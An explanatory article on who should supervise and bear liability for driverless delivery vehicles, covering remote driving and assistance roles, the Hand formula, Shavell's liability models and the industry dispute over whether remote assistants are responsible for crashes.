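# Who should supervise driverless delivery vehicles and other unmanned systems that carry no passengers

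## What a driver does, and who can do it when nobody is aboard

Driverless delivery vehicles carry goods with no person aboard. On land they range from small robots to vans and heavy trucks, and drones and crewless cargo ships do similar work. AAMVA's *Automated Delivery Vehicles and Devices Whitepaper* (2021), from the association of US and Canadian motor vehicle agencies, distinguishes two kinds of land vehicle. An automated delivery vehicle is a motor vehicle that delivers goods, carries no people and runs on an automated driving system. A personal delivery device is a robot, sometimes half the size of a public mailbox, that falls outside the legal definition of a motor vehicle and travels mainly on sidewalks and paths. Software does most of the driving in both, but people still watch over the machines, help them when they get stuck and answer for the harm they do. The term "supervising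 human" covers anyone who has one of those tasks. A licensed adult in the driving seat is the natural candidate, but when nobody is aboard, the task has to go to someone outside the vehicle.

### One trip, made twice

Suppose an automated van carries a week's shopping across a suburb. On Monday a licensed adult sits in the driving seat while the software drives. A fallen branch blocks the lane and the van stops, so she takes the wheel and steers round it. Later a cyclist falls against the van. She gets out, checks whether he is hurt, calls an ambulance and gives her name to the police. On Tuesday the van makes the same trip with nobody aboard, and the same two incidents occur.

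Monday's driver did five jobs, or stood ready to do them:

- control: steering, braking and accelerating;
- watching: keeping an eye on the road and on how the van behaves;
- takeover: making the van safe, or getting it moving again, when the automation fails or reaches its limits;
- the scene: dealing with the people around the van, from an injured cyclist to a police officer;
- answering to the law: being the person who holds the licence, owes the duties and faces the penalty.

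Engineers use the term "dynamic driving task" for control and watching together. The term comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the standard that sorts driving automation into six levels, from none (Level 0) to full (Level 5). Takeover is called "fallback". Bogdoll, Orf and colleagues (2021) explain in *Taxonomy and Survey on Remote Human Input Systems for Driving Automation Systems* that a Level 3 system performs the whole driving task but can rely on a human who stands ready to take over, while systems at Levels 4 and 5 must manage the fallback on their own. A van with nobody aboard therefore needs either Level 4 automation or a remote human who can take over in time through a data link.

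When a Level 4 system cannot continue, it is meant to reach a minimal risk condition, which is a stable stop, usually at the roadside, that lowers the risk of a crash. The Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, compared ways a remotely driven vehicle could stop after losing its connection in *Remote Driving* (2023), its advice to the British government. If the vehicle brakes in a straight line where the lane curves left, it may cross the centre line and stop in front of oncoming traffic. Following the lane while braking avoids that, but another vehicle may hit it from behind. Driving on to a proper stopping place is safer still, but several respondents to the Commission thought this would require something close to a full automated driving system. The same stopping risks apply to Tuesday's van. Even if it stops safely, the branch is still in the road, the van is in the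 way of other traffic and a cyclist is on the ground.

The engineering terms cover neither what a driver does at the scene nor a driver's legal duties, which extend beyond operating the vehicle's controls. A British driver is responsible for insurance, loading, roadworthiness, accident reports and children's seat belts. The Law Commission points to a list of 81 common offences that may apply to a driver.

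### Why the occupant looks like the obvious choice

Monday's driver was in the van anyway, so nobody had to pay her extra to be there. She could see the road and stop the van by pressing the brake. She had a reason to pay attention because a crash might have hurt her. The police officer found her easily.

A remote driver has to make up for most of this. The Law Commission collected complaints that remote drivers judge depth from a flat image, do not feel the van accelerate, and miss the slight change in steering that indicates an icy road. The Motor Insurers' Bureau added that they cannot smell an engine fire. Remote drivers may also have to resist feeling as if they are playing a video game, because a collision cannot hurt them. That is plausible, but the Commission presents it as a concern and gives no measurement of how much worse such people drive.

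Most of the argument fails for most passengers too. Someone in the back seat of a robotaxi is present, at risk and easy to identify, but has no controls within reach and may be asleep. A child can do even less. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, once proposed that an automated car with manual controls should not move while a child sits in the driver's seat. The concern was injury rather than supervision, since designers fit the steering column and air bag at that seat to adults. *Occupant Protection for Vehicles With Automated Driving Systems* (2022), the final rule, left the requirement out because the agency wanted to know more about the risk.

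Having a drunk adult in the driving seat may be worse than having nobody there. The Law Commission describes a British case in which a drunk man released the parking brake and let a car roll 30 feet, with the steering locked and no key in the ignition. The court convicted him of driving under the influence. In a 2018 case, a man set his car's driver assistance to 40 miles an hour on a motorway and moved to the passenger seat. He pleaded guilty to dangerous driving, so he still counted as the driver after leaving the driver's seat.

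Whether a vehicle needs outside help with control, monitoring and takeover depends on whether an occupant is able to drive and has a duty to do so when needed, which is roughly the British idea of a user-in-charge. A robotaxi with a sleeping passenger therefore needs this help as much as a van full of groceries does. The passenger can still help in smaller ways, such as shutting a door, calling for help, telling the police what happened or complaining when the car sits still for twenty minutes. If a grocery van stops in a quiet street and its data link fails, it may be a while before anyone notices.

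### The danger that stays when the people leave

An empty vehicle has no occupant to protect, so in its 2022 rule NHTSA exempted trucks with no place for a person from a series of occupant protection standards, including those for windshields and the protection of occupants in a crash. Nuro, a US developer of small driverless delivery vehicles, argued that such vehicles would also do less harm to whoever they collided with, because they can be lighter and smaller. NHTSA disagreed. The exemption has no weight limit, and the American Trucking Associations had specifically welcomed it for trucks above 10,000 pounds. A manufacturer with no occupant to protect might also tolerate more risk to other people in order to protect its cargo. The agency had no evidence of such harm, but there were hardly any occupant-less vehicles on the road from which to collect it.

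Most people killed in crashes involving large trucks are outside the truck. IIHS's *Fatality Facts 2024 Large trucks* (2026), from a research institute funded by US insurers, counts 5,340 deaths in such crashes in 2024. Truck occupants made up 17% of the dead, while 62% were in cars and other passenger vehicles and 19% were pedestrians, cyclists or motorcyclists. If the trucks had had nobody aboard and had crashed in the same way, about 4,400 people would still have died.

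The same figures weaken the idea that occupants take care because they share the danger. In two-vehicle crashes between a large truck and a passenger vehicle, IIHS found that 96% of the occupants who died were in the passenger vehicle. Truckers have reason to fear a rollover or a collision with another truck, but in a crash with a small car they are in much less danger than the people in the car.

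### Driving, assisting and watching from a distance

Once the cab is empty, any human control has to travel over a data link. Remote driving means steering, braking and accelerating a vehicle from somewhere else. In remote assistance, a worker called a remote assistant gives advice or approval to a vehicle whose software keeps control of its motion. Assistance comes in response to events. According to AVSC (2023), a consortium of automated vehicle companies, the vehicle usually meets circumstances beyond its design, heads for a minimal risk condition, and can send a request for guidance to a human. Monitoring involves less interaction than either remote driving or remote assistance. *Introducing ROADS* (2025), a comparison of ways to help automated vehicles through road works, treats it as a one-way stream of information from the vehicle to the operator.

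It is hard to say where remote assistance ends and remote driving begins. *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles* (Shi, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) divides the vehicle's software into three stages, Sense, Plan and Act, and distinguishes assistance from driving by which stage receives the worker's input. Suppose a delivery van has stopped because of a dark shape in the lane. If a worker tells it that the shape is a shadow, she supplies information to Sense. If the shape is a branch and she sends a path around it, her input goes to Plan, where the software can still check, change or reject it. She is assisting in both cases. She becomes a remote driver only when her commands go straight to Act, the controllers and actuators that steer and brake the van.

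On this view, the equipment on her desk does not show whether she is driving the van or assisting it. Shi and colleagues describe an assistant who uses a steering wheel to show whether she would go round an object or over it. The software treats the movement as an answer to a question, and her wheel does not directly steer the van. They also do not treat monitoring as a separate job, because a person can only watch well if she knows what to watch for. A remote driver must watch throughout, while an assistant must keep watching only if her advice takes the van outside the conditions its software can handle. For example, telling the van to drive through an area where it detected an obstacle may cancel its own protection against a collision.

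Definitions differ on whether a worker is a driver if she watches a van continuously but her only control is a stop button. The Law Commission counts her as one, since its definition includes anyone who monitors "with a view to immediate and safety-critical intervention" in how the vehicle drives. BSI (2023), the British standards body, also excludes such interventions from its definition of remote assistance. Shi and colleagues count it as assistance when a worker notices a defect and shuts the system down on her own initiative, and they cite earlier work that puts an order to stop in a third category, "remote intervention". The classification matters because a driver can commit many offences that an assistant cannot.

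Phil Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, considers the choice between "driver" and "assistant" too crude. Koopman, in *Human Roles in AVs and Embodied AI Systems*, lists six roles, each of which a person can fill on site or remotely. His own examples come mostly from robotaxis, but deliveries supply them just as easily:

- The operator runs at least one continuous control loop, such as steering. A remote driver who takes a truck from the motorway exit to the loading dock is an operator.
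- The supervisor watches all the time and steps in when needed, whether or not the machine requests help. An employee who walks beside a sidewalk robot with a stop button does this.
- The decider answers a specific question from the software, for example whether a delivery van can safely drive over the bag in its lane.
- The responder deals with an incident that has no ready-made answer, such as a robot on its side in a ditch or a truck after a collision.
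- The standby worker waits, alert enough to take on another role within the time allowed. A night shift in a van fleet's control room consists largely of this.
- The maintainer charges, cleans, repairs and checks. At a delivery depot that includes calibrating a van's cameras before the morning round.

Koopman distinguishes a supervisor, who must notice problems, from a decider, who only makes a decision when the software detects a problem and sends a request. A decider is free between requests, but nobody will catch an error that the software fails to detect. Koopman holds that all six roles carry some responsibility for safety, which robotaxi companies dispute for remote assistants.

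### Who could take over the five jobs

Nine candidates remain once Monday's driver has gone. Two are companies at the centre of the business: the fleet operator, which runs the vehicles in service, and the developer, which builds the automated driving system and vouches for its safety. One company may be both. The recipient is the person who ordered or receives the goods. What each candidate could do, whatever the law of a particular country now requires, looks like this:

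| Candidate | Control | Watching | Takeover | The scene | Answering to the law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote assistant | No, advice only | On request, or by choice | Can suggest a path or order a stop | By voice | In part |
| Remote driver | Yes, while the link holds | Yes | Yes | By voice | Yes, as a driver |
| Fleet operator | Through staff | Through staff | Through staff | Through staff | Yes, as a company |
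| Developer | Through design | Through software | Through the automatic stop | Through instructions to police | Yes, as a company |
| Outside contractor | If it employs remote drivers | Yes | Yes | Yes, with a roadside crew | For its own work |
| Shipper | No | No | No | No | For the load |
| Recipient | No | At the door | No | At the door | Hardly |
| On-board attendant | With controls and a licence | Yes | Can at least stop the vehicle | Yes | In part |
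| Whoever is at the scene | No | By chance | Can move a small robot | Yes | No |

A remote driver comes closest to replacing a driver on board. The Law Commission notes that US officials let Nuro use its remote operator as a stand-in for the driver when certifying a vehicle, while regarding remote control as a backup. At the scene of a crash, however, a person in a control room cannot give first aid or make an injured cyclist move closer to a microphone, and will struggle to build rapport with someone who is angry, dazed or in shock. A remote driver also cannot see that the tyres are bald or that the van is overloaded. She depends on the depot for that and, in the case of the load, also on the shipper, who knows what is in the boxes and what they weigh.

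A fleet operator can fill nearly every cell of the table by hiring people, and a contractor can do much the same for a fee. But neither can be a driver in the old sense. In arguing against treating software as a driver, the Law Commission observes that age limits, breath tests and prison sentences presuppose a human being. The same objection applies to a company, though a company can still hold a licence, keep records, pay damages and lose its permission to operate.

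The developer's control differs because most of it comes before the trip. Firlej and Taeihagh (2020), in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, distinguish direct control, such as an operator's power to override a machine, from indirect control, which concerns how far people can trust the machine's performance. In the US weapons policy they examine, that trust rests on design, verification and realistic testing. A developer of delivery vans has plenty of indirect control because it decides how a van will react to a branch long before the van meets one, but it may have nobody watching when that happens.

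An attendant on board solves the problem of having nobody at the scene, but brings back the wage that automation was meant to save. Being on board does not by itself make the attendant a driver. British rules require attendants for some abnormal loads, to look after the load and warn the driver of danger. The attendant must be additional to the driver. For sidewalk robots, AAMVA recommended that an employee of the testing company accompany each device until the company can safely supervise it remotely.

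The recipient and the passer-by are the only unpaid candidates left, and neither agreed to supervise anything. A recipient who is at home can unload the groceries, shut the hatch and report that the van is blocking the drive. A passer-by may be the first person to reach the cyclist. AAMVA planned for such people when it advised regulators to require a plan that tells police how to deal with each device, and to require the testing company's name and contact details on the outside. A pedestrian can perhaps lift a small robot out of a doorway, but if a forty-ton truck is blocking two lanes, the most anyone can do is ring the number and rely on whoever answers.

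Several people can share a driver's work, and British courts have found two people to be driving one car at the same time. On Tuesday a remote assistant might approve the path round the branch, a contractor's crew might attend to the cyclist, and the fleet operator might file the accident report. If the cyclist wants compensation, he has to find out whether the assistant, the crew, the operator or the developer made the mistake.

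## How liability theory chooses who should pay

If an injured cyclist can sue a company, the company has a reason to prevent the next crash. Economists who study accident law start from this effect on behaviour. They treat compensation as a partly separate matter, because insurance can also pay victims. They would usually hold liable a party that could have prevented the harm at a reasonable cost and has enough money for the threat of a lawsuit to matter.

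### The barge with nobody aboard

The best-known American test for reasonable care comes from a case about unattended cargo. In January 1944 the barge *Anna C* lay at a New York pier with a load of flour. The bargee, whose job was to look after it, had gone ashore the evening before. Men from a tug adjusted its mooring lines while moving other barges. The lines failed and six barges drifted off. The *Anna C* struck a tanker, whose propeller broke a hole in the barge. Two nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept it afloat, but nobody was aboard to notice the leak, and it sank.

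In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), Judge Learned Hand divided the loss into two parts. The barge's owner could recover the collision damage in full, because the tug's men would have ignored a bargee who tried to stop the drift. But the owner had to bear a third of the damage from the sinking, because a bargee on board could have gone below, found the hole and called for help.

Hand compared three quantities to explain when an owner must keep someone aboard: the probability that the barge breaks away (P), the injury if she does (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). Under this test, known as the Hand formula, the owner is liable for leaving out a precaution if B is less than P × L. Whether an attendant is required therefore depends on the conditions, because P and L rise in a storm or a crowded harbour and fall in quiet water. Hand also wrote that the barge must not be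 "the bargee's prison". The court required an attendant only during daylight working hours, in a harbour busy with wartime traffic, and left the question of nights open. By the same reasoning, an attendant for a delivery robot is easier to justify outside a school at closing time than on an empty path at dawn.

Few precautions remove a risk altogether, so economists apply the formula to each further precaution in turn. *Automatorts* (Talley, 2019), a draft paper on accident law and automated vehicles, describes due care as taking each further precaution whose expected benefit exceeds its cost.

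### Three legal rules

Hand's test belongs to the law of negligence, under which someone who causes harm pays only if she failed to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, she pays for the harm she causes, however careful she was. Product liability makes a maker or seller responsible for harm caused by a defective product.

American courts often call product liability "strict", but Talley warns against taking the label literally. Courts come close to real strict liability for manufacturing defects, such as a badly cast wheel. For design defects, they usually apply a test closer to negligence and ask whether the design was unreasonably dangerous. Faulty driving code is hard to classify because it is arguably part of both the van's design and its manufacture. Product liability does extend beyond the original sale. In *MacPherson v. Buick* (1916), a New York court let a man sue the manufacturer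 after a wheel collapsed on the car he had bought from a dealer. The court based the manufacturer's duty on the danger to people other than its direct buyer.

### A worked example at $2 a delivery

In an invented example, a crash costs $200,000 and happens once in 100,000 deliveries, so each delivery carries an expected loss of $2. The fleet operator can have its staff do an extra check of the cameras and the route before each trip, which costs $0.50 and halves the risk. The recipient could instead watch the van's progress on an app, which takes $5 worth of time and prevents $0.20 of expected harm.

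In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that accident costs should fall on the cheapest cost avoider, the party who can prevent accidents at the lowest cost. The fleet operator spends $0.50 to prevent $1 of harm, while the recipient would have to spend $25. Making the recipient pay for crashes would therefore prevent almost none of them, and under Hand's test a recipient who ignores the app is not careless.

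If the fleet operator is strictly liable, it expects to pay $2 per delivery without the check. With the check it expects to pay $1.50, made up of $0.50 for the check and $1 in damages, so it does the check. It also does the check under a negligence rule, because a careful operator is not liable.

Strict liability and negligence differ in how many trips they encourage. Wagner, in *Double Liability for Autonomous Vehicles?*, cites a 1980 finding by Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, that both rules give people a reason to take care, but only strict liability also influences how much of a risky activity they undertake. Suppose one delivery is worth $1.20 to the operator after its other costs. The check costs $0.50 and the remaining risk $1.00, so the trip does more harm than good. Under strict liability, the operator would bear both costs, lose $0.30 and therefore cancel the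 trip. Under negligence, it would pay only for the check, make $0.70 and send the van.

### When the person who should pay has no money

A remote worker might be able to do the same check for the same $0.50, which would make her as good a candidate for liability as the fleet operator on cost alone. Suppose the law makes her personally and strictly liable, and she has $20,000 in assets.

Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, analysed people in her position. Someone who spends x on care faces a probability p(x) of causing a loss L. Society does best when she chooses x to minimise x + p(x)L. If her assets, y, are smaller than L, she can pay at most y, so a risk-neutral person minimises x + p(x)y instead. Because the worker has only a tenth of what a crash costs, she expects to lose $0.20 per delivery, and halving the risk saves her $0.10. She will not spend $0.50 to halve it, and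 if the van hits the cyclist, he can collect at most $20,000 of his $200,000 loss.

A negligence rule helps a little. Shavell showed that it gives people a stronger incentive to take care than strict liability does, because due care removes their liability entirely instead of only making it less likely. The worker would save the whole $0.20 by doing the check, which is still too little. With these numbers, the check is worthwhile for a strictly liable person only if she has more than $100,000, and for a person liable for negligence only if she has more than $50,000.

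The worker could insure herself for the full $200,000, but this makes the van safer only if the insurer can confirm that she does the check. Then a fair premium falls from $2 to $1 per delivery, and she has good reason to spend the $0.50. If the insurer cannot confirm it, her premium stays the same whatever she does, and she loses even the $0.10 incentive she had before. Shavell thought insurers could verify safety equipment more easily than behaviour. In a control room, an insurer can confirm the number of screens, and perhaps the logged checks, but will find it harder to tell whether anyone is paying attention.

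She is also unlikely to buy the policy voluntarily, because nine-tenths of the premium would cover losses she could never have paid herself. The law would have to require it. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) finds that compulsory cover tends to help when insurers can see how careful the policyholder is, and can do harm when they cannot. It may also exclude people who cannot afford the premium, even when their activity is worth its risks. For a shift of 100 deliveries, even the lower premium comes to $100, which our worker would presumably ask the fleet operator to pay.

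A contract between the worker and the operator can shift the cost from one to the other, but it cannot add to the money available to pay it. If she promises to repay the operator for every crash, her promise is worth at most $20,000. If the operator promises to pay her judgments, it faces the full $2 and has a reason to make sure she does the check. The operator will not make that promise if the law already lets it leave the loss with her and the victim.

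The law imposes much the same arrangement through vicarious liability, which makes employers pay for wrongs their workers commit on the job. Shavell explained in 1986 that extending liability to another party reduces risk to the extent that this party has assets at stake and can control what the injurer does. A fleet operator can train the worker, limit how many vans she handles and refuse to dispatch a van until she has logged the check. If the check counts as due care, the operator saves the full $2 when she does it, because a careful worker has committed no wrong for which the operator would be liable.

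| Who bears the loss | Saving per delivery from the $0.50 check | Worth doing? |
|---|---|---|
| Fleet operator, strictly liable | $1.00 | Yes |
| Worker with $20,000, strictly liable | $0.10 | No |
| Worker with $20,000, liable for negligence | $0.20 | No |
| Worker with full insurance, insurer sees the check | $1.00 | Yes |
| Worker with full insurance, insurer cannot see it | Nothing | No |
| Employer, liable for the worker's negligence | $2.00 | Yes |

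The table is based on the assumption that the company can pay. A fleet operator that keeps only $40,000 in the business would skip the check under either rule, and the same problem arises with a contractor that supplies remote workers but owns very little. The law can require such firms to hold insurance or a minimum amount of assets, or let victims claim against a parent company. Each remedy has a drawback. Shavell showed that a minimum asset rule also keeps out some people whose activity is worth more than the harm it risks, so the best minimum is lower than the full harm an accident could cause. His 2005 model is about individuals, although he expects many of its conclusions to hold for firms.

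### Fleet operator or developer

If the fleet operator and the developer are separate companies and both can pay, which one should pay depends largely on what each controls. The developer writes the driving software, chooses the sensors and decides how much testing is enough. The fleet operator cleans the cameras, replaces the tyres, picks the routes and hours, and decides how many trips to run. Some jobs depend on both companies. For example, the developer may issue a software update that the operator is slow to install.

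The strongest reason to hold the developer liable is that users have little control over the software. *Liability for Robots* notes that a human driver can react to a blown tyre, but concludes that an average consumer can do little about defective code. A fleet operator knows more than a consumer, but it may not be able to inspect or change the code either.

Courts also struggle to judge software. In *On the Redesign of Accident Liability for the World of Autonomous Vehicles*, Shavell (2019) doubts that a judge could decide whether sensors should detect black ice, or how far a manufacturer should test a new material. Under negligence, a court has to set a standard for each such choice and may overlook some choices. A strictly liable developer has to weigh them all itself because it pays for the resulting crashes.

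One reason to hold the fleet operator liable is that it usually decides the routes and the number of trips. Shavell expects large commercial users such as Amazon, FedEx and UPS to consider route, time of day and weather if they must pay for accidents. A developer can restrict where its software will run, but it does not usually decide whether a small delivery is worth a trip across town in the rain.

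The choice of whom to hold liable matters less when the parties can contract with each other. Suppose the $0.50 precaution is a software change that only the developer can make. If the law puts the $2 loss on the fleet operator, the operator gains by paying the developer anything up to $1 for the change, and the developer gains from any price above $0.50. If the law puts the loss on the developer, the developer still makes the change and adds the remaining $1 of risk to its price. Talley relies on this reasoning when he treats the designer and the user of an automated vehicle as one party. He says this sacrifices little if contracting between them costs almost nothing.

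How the developer charges for liability still affects which trips the operator makes. If the developer recovers its liability costs through a higher purchase price, the operator pays nothing extra for another trip and goes ahead with the wasteful $1.20 delivery. Shavell concludes that manufacturers would charge by the mile instead. For deliveries, a fee of $1.50 per trip, covering both the software change and the remaining risk, would lead the operator to cancel the $1.20 delivery.

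Bargaining fails when one company cannot tell what the other is doing. In the example, a fleet making 1,000 deliveries a month would have a crash about once every eight years, so its operator could not tell from its own record whether the software change had halved the risk. A developer supplying 100 such fleets would see about one crash a month and could find out much sooner. Likewise, a developer may not know that a depot has stopped cleaning its cameras.

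A contract also binds only the companies that sign it. The cyclist can sue whichever company the law makes liable, and the contract matters to him only if that company runs out of money. This favours having the fleet operator pay him first and then recover the money from the developer if the software caused the crash. The operator's vehicle hit him, and the operator is better able than he is to argue about code. If the operator is small and uninsured, the cyclist also needs a claim against the developer.

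### What the formal models find

Shavell analyzes strict liability in a simplified model where every vehicle is fully autonomous, every accident involves exactly two vehicles, and each owner loses $25,000. The model also assumes that owners are risk-neutral, manufacturers compete, and buyers know how safe each vehicle is. If A and B crash, strict liability makes each pay the other $25,000. Each owner still ends up $25,000 worse off, just as if neither could sue, although the accident's total cost is $50,000.

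Both owners therefore spend too little on safety. In one of Shavell's examples, A can spend another $1,000 on a safer vehicle and prevent an average of 0.025 accidents. This would avoid $1,250 of harm, but A would save only $625, so A doesn't spend the money. Making manufacturers pay for the harm doesn't change this, because they pass the cost on in mileage fees while the owners collect compensation. If manufacturers are liable only for unsafe designs, the vehicles are safe enough, but people travel too much.

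Shavell's solution is strict liability with damages paid to the state. A would bear A's own loss and pay the state for B's, which adds up to the full $50,000. Victims would rely on their own insurance. Both sides would have a strong motive to hide the crash, so the scheme depends on vehicles recording accidents electronically and on a duty to report them.

The result does not apply well to a van that hits a cyclist. The van's owner may lose a headlamp and some groceries, while the cyclist loses far more. Shavell accepts that ordinary strict liability may work tolerably well when injurers suffer little harm themselves, provided they have a defence if the victim was careless. In the $2 example, a strictly liable fleet operator already faces the whole $200,000. Paying the state makes more sense when two delivery vans collide.

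Talley models a collision between an automated vehicle and a person, which is closer to the delivery case. In the model, a human driver can adapt to any situation with some effort. The software always avoids the accident in situations its designer prepared it for, but does nothing useful in others. The company decides in advance how wide a range of situations to prepare for, and widening that range becomes increasingly expensive.

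With no liability, the company spends nothing on widening the range. With strict liability and no defence, pedestrians and cyclists stop taking care because they expect full compensation, and the company overspends to offset their carelessness. This account probably overstates the problem, since money does not fully make up for a broken leg. Negligence applied to the design, or strict liability with a defence for the victim's carelessness, can produce the right amount of care on both sides. Damages may have to exceed the victim's loss, because a poorly designed vehicle also forces everyone around it to be more careful.

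Talley's draft leaves vehicles with human monitors for later work. It also treats the designer and user as one party, so it can't be used to decide whether the developer or the fleet operator should pay. Ezra Friedman and Talley later developed the model together. Shavell notes that they emphasize whether victims can tell that a vehicle is autonomous, which is easy with a knee-high sidewalk robot but may be harder with a van.

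*Liability Design for Autonomous Vehicles and Human-Driven Vehicles* (Di, Chen and Talley, 2020) adds a lawmaker to make a three-level game. The lawmaker sets standards of care for human drivers and automated vehicles. A single manufacturer then chooses how good its sensors will be. Finally, human drivers decide how carefully to drive, knowing whether the vehicle they meet is automated. After a crash, the parties split the loss according to how each one's care compares with its standard. If both have the same standard and the automated vehicle is twice as careful, its manufacturer pays a third of the loss. If the lawmaker doubles the standard for automated vehicles, the manufacturer pays half.

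In simulations of this game, human drivers could become less careful when they believed the roads had become safer, and the choice of liability rule then considerably affected total costs. Di and colleagues assume Level 5 automation and sensors that provide care more cheaply than people do. Their model leaves out both a fleet operator that decides how many vans to run and a remote worker who might approve the wrong path, so it is of limited help in choosing between them.

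### Slower adoption, and the separate question of who watches

Strict liability may discourage vehicles that would reduce harm. Marchant and Bazzi (2020), in *Autonomous Vehicles and Liability*, call manufacturers' worries about liability one of the greatest obstacles to faster deployment and conclude that the worries are justified. Continuing the invented example, suppose a careful human driver causes $3 of expected harm per delivery and a checked driverless van causes $1. Under negligence, the human driver and her employer pay nothing for crashes that happen despite reasonable care. If driverless vans are subject to strict liability, their operator pays the $1, so the safer van has higher liability costs.

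Talley makes the same point about combining strict liability for automated vehicles with negligence for human drivers. The distortion comes from the difference between the two rules, so one solution is to apply the same rule to both kinds of vehicle. Shavell would in principle apply his strict rule to conventional cars too. Epstein (2019), in *Liability Rules for Autonomous Vehicles*, defends traditional legal relations as a way to encourage innovation. How much the extra $1 slows adoption depends on how much the operator saves in wages by removing the driver.

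Deciding who should pay does not settle who should watch the van. In the *Anna C* case the owner bore part of the loss, although it was the bargee who should have been aboard. A fleet operator that faces $2 of expected loss per delivery may hire a remote worker, but it may also buy better sensors, slow the van down or pay for the crashes. If a human watcher costs $3 per delivery and prevents $1 of harm, a liable company will leave the van unwatched, and that would not be negligent under Hand's test. Anyone who still wants a human to watch needs a different argument, such as that an injured person should always be able to reach someone.

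Criminal law can also motivate a worker with few assets. Shavell notes that people whom a damages claim would not deter may still fear prison, although punishment is costly for society. The threat can only work if the worker is able to prevent the crash. She cannot stop the van in time if her video freezes two seconds before it reaches the cyclist.

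## The dispute over whether a remote assistant is responsible

Suppose a driverless delivery van stops at a fallen branch, and its software plans a path around it through the oncoming lane. A remote assistant sees the path and approves it. The van pulls out and hits a cyclist coming the other way. Companies that run driverless fleets mostly hold that the assistant had no responsibility for safety, because the software was driving. Koopman replies that her decision helped cause the crash, and that denying this makes it harder for the cyclist to get compensation.

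### The industry position

The industry holds that the software drives the whole time, even just after a remote assistant answers a request. Waymo, a US robotaxi company, says in its post *Advice, not control* (2026) that assistants respond to specific requests with advice that the system "can decide to use or reject". The vehicle can stay stopped if no useful answer comes. By this reasoning, a poor answer should delay the vehicle but not kill anyone.

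Much of this dispute stems from the best practice on remote assistance that the AVSC consortium issued in 2023. Koopman quotes its key sentence, which says that assistance may help with some tasks that matter to the trip but "cannot perform safety critical functions like the DDT" (the dynamic driving task). AutoVision News' *AVSC Best Practice Defines Differences Between Remote Assistance & Remote Driving* explains that nobody therefore expects an assistant to notice a danger and intervene. The assistant's job is to save the fleet operator the cost and delay of sending someone out to a stuck vehicle.

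The consortium's best practice is good evidence of what the industry thinks. According to SAE Update (2024), the consortium publishes a best practice only when all its members agree. AutoVision News listed Aurora, Cruise, GM, Waymo and Zoox among the core members. The consortium's work also covers cargo vehicles. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* records a proposal to cite the best practice in UN guidance.

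The engineering case is better than it may sound. The van should detect the cyclist and brake, so the assistant's mistake should injure him only if the software also fails. Shi and colleagues support this argument only while the vehicle stays within the conditions its software can handle, and an assistant's advice can take it outside them.

The software's check on the assistant is also likely to be weakest where the van needs help. Software that cannot tell whether a light is red has no good way to catch an assistant who gets the colour wrong, although it may still brake for crossing traffic. *All Robotaxis Have Remote Drivers* (Koopman, 2025) describes a case in San Francisco in which an assistant told a Waymo robotaxi that a red light was green. The robotaxi entered the intersection, and a moped rider who had a green light fell. In January 2026 a robotaxi passed a stopped school bus after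 another assistant gave it a wrong answer.

Whether a vehicle can safely stop and wait for help depends on its speed and surroundings. MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, worked with industry partners on *A Multi-Domain Review of Challenges and Lessons Learned* (Rudin, Lettie and colleagues, 2025), a study of control rooms. Developers told the researchers that assistance takes place while the vehicle is at a complete stop. That suits a van on a suburban street, but a truck that stops suddenly on a motorway creates a new danger, so it may need help while moving. Rudin and colleagues advise companies to treat remote assistance as safety-critical until they have enough evidence that it adds no risk.

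Companies also choose their assistants as though mistakes matter. Waymo requires a driving licence and checks driving history, drug use and colour vision. AVSC (2026) has since issued a second best practice, on assistants' training and human factors. In *Remote Operators and Their Accountability*, the journalist Junko Yoshida reports Koopman's speculation that companies know their assistants affect safety but do not want to admit it because regulation would follow. But a company might equally screen its staff to keep vehicles moving, and AVSC gives public trust as one aim of its training guidance.

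### The guided streetcar

Koopman, in *Laundering Accountability with Embodied AI*, tests the industry position with a thought experiment. A vehicle like a streetcar shares the road with other traffic and follows a painted line or a buried wire, so nobody has to steer. The only decision is whether to stop or go at traffic lights. A person wrongly sends it through a red light and it hits someone. Koopman then changes the arrangement one step at a time:

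1. The person sits in the cab with an accelerator and a brake. She mistakes red for green and presses the accelerator. She is the driver, and the victim can bring a negligence claim that reaches her employer.
2. She moves to a remote centre with a video feed and the same pedals. If a competent driver would have seen the red light on the screen, she is as responsible as before.
3. Two buttons on a touch screen, "stop" and "go", replace the pedals.
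4. Software now handles the lights, but she watches all the time and must press "stop" if it misses a red one.
5. When the software is uncertain about a light, the vehicle stops and a prompt asks her whether the light is green or red. She answers with the same two buttons.
6. The software becomes so reliable that nobody watches between prompts. Workers in a call centre connect to a vehicle only when a prompt appears. After a crash, investigators discover that "go" is just one input to a machine learning system, although its training practically guarantees that the vehicle moves when she presses the button.
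7. The company leaves the system exactly as it was. It renames her a "remote assistant" and announces that its staff give advice but do not directly drive.

Koopman can find no step at which a remote assistant stops being responsible, apart from the company's announcement that the assistant no longer is. At a Senate hearing in February 2026, Waymo described an assistant's information as "just one additional input". Koopman answered in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* that an accelerator pedal has also been one computer input among many for decades.

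Under Shi and colleagues' test, she would count as an assistant in step 6, provided the software treats "go" as information about the light rather than as a command to the motors. An engineer needs that distinction to know what the vehicle can still check. It does not settle whether she was careless, because she could see the red light either way.

The streetcar example favours Koopman's argument because he stipulates that "go" almost always produces movement, and a person can usually judge the colour of a light from a single picture. The van's path round the branch is a harder case because the software may revise it, and the cyclist may come into view only after the assistant has clicked. She also has less control in the call centre than she had in the cab. In step 4 she was already watching the road, but in step 6 she connects to an unfamiliar junction and has to make sense of it quickly.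 The argument therefore gives good grounds for holding her responsible for her answer, but not for giving her all of a driver's duties. Koopman accepts this limit, since he makes the decider responsible only for the particular decision or approval.

### Negligence or product liability

Koopman thinks companies have a financial reason to take step 7. If the assistant was careless, the cyclist can bring a negligence claim against her and, through vicarious liability, her employer. He can show a jury what was on her screen and ask whether a reasonably careful person would have approved the path. If only the software was driving, he has to claim that the product was defective, which may mean paying experts to reverse-engineer the code. Yoshida, in *Robotaxi's Million Dollar Question*, quotes Koopman's view that product defect claims are too expensive and that individual victims are unlikely to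 win them.

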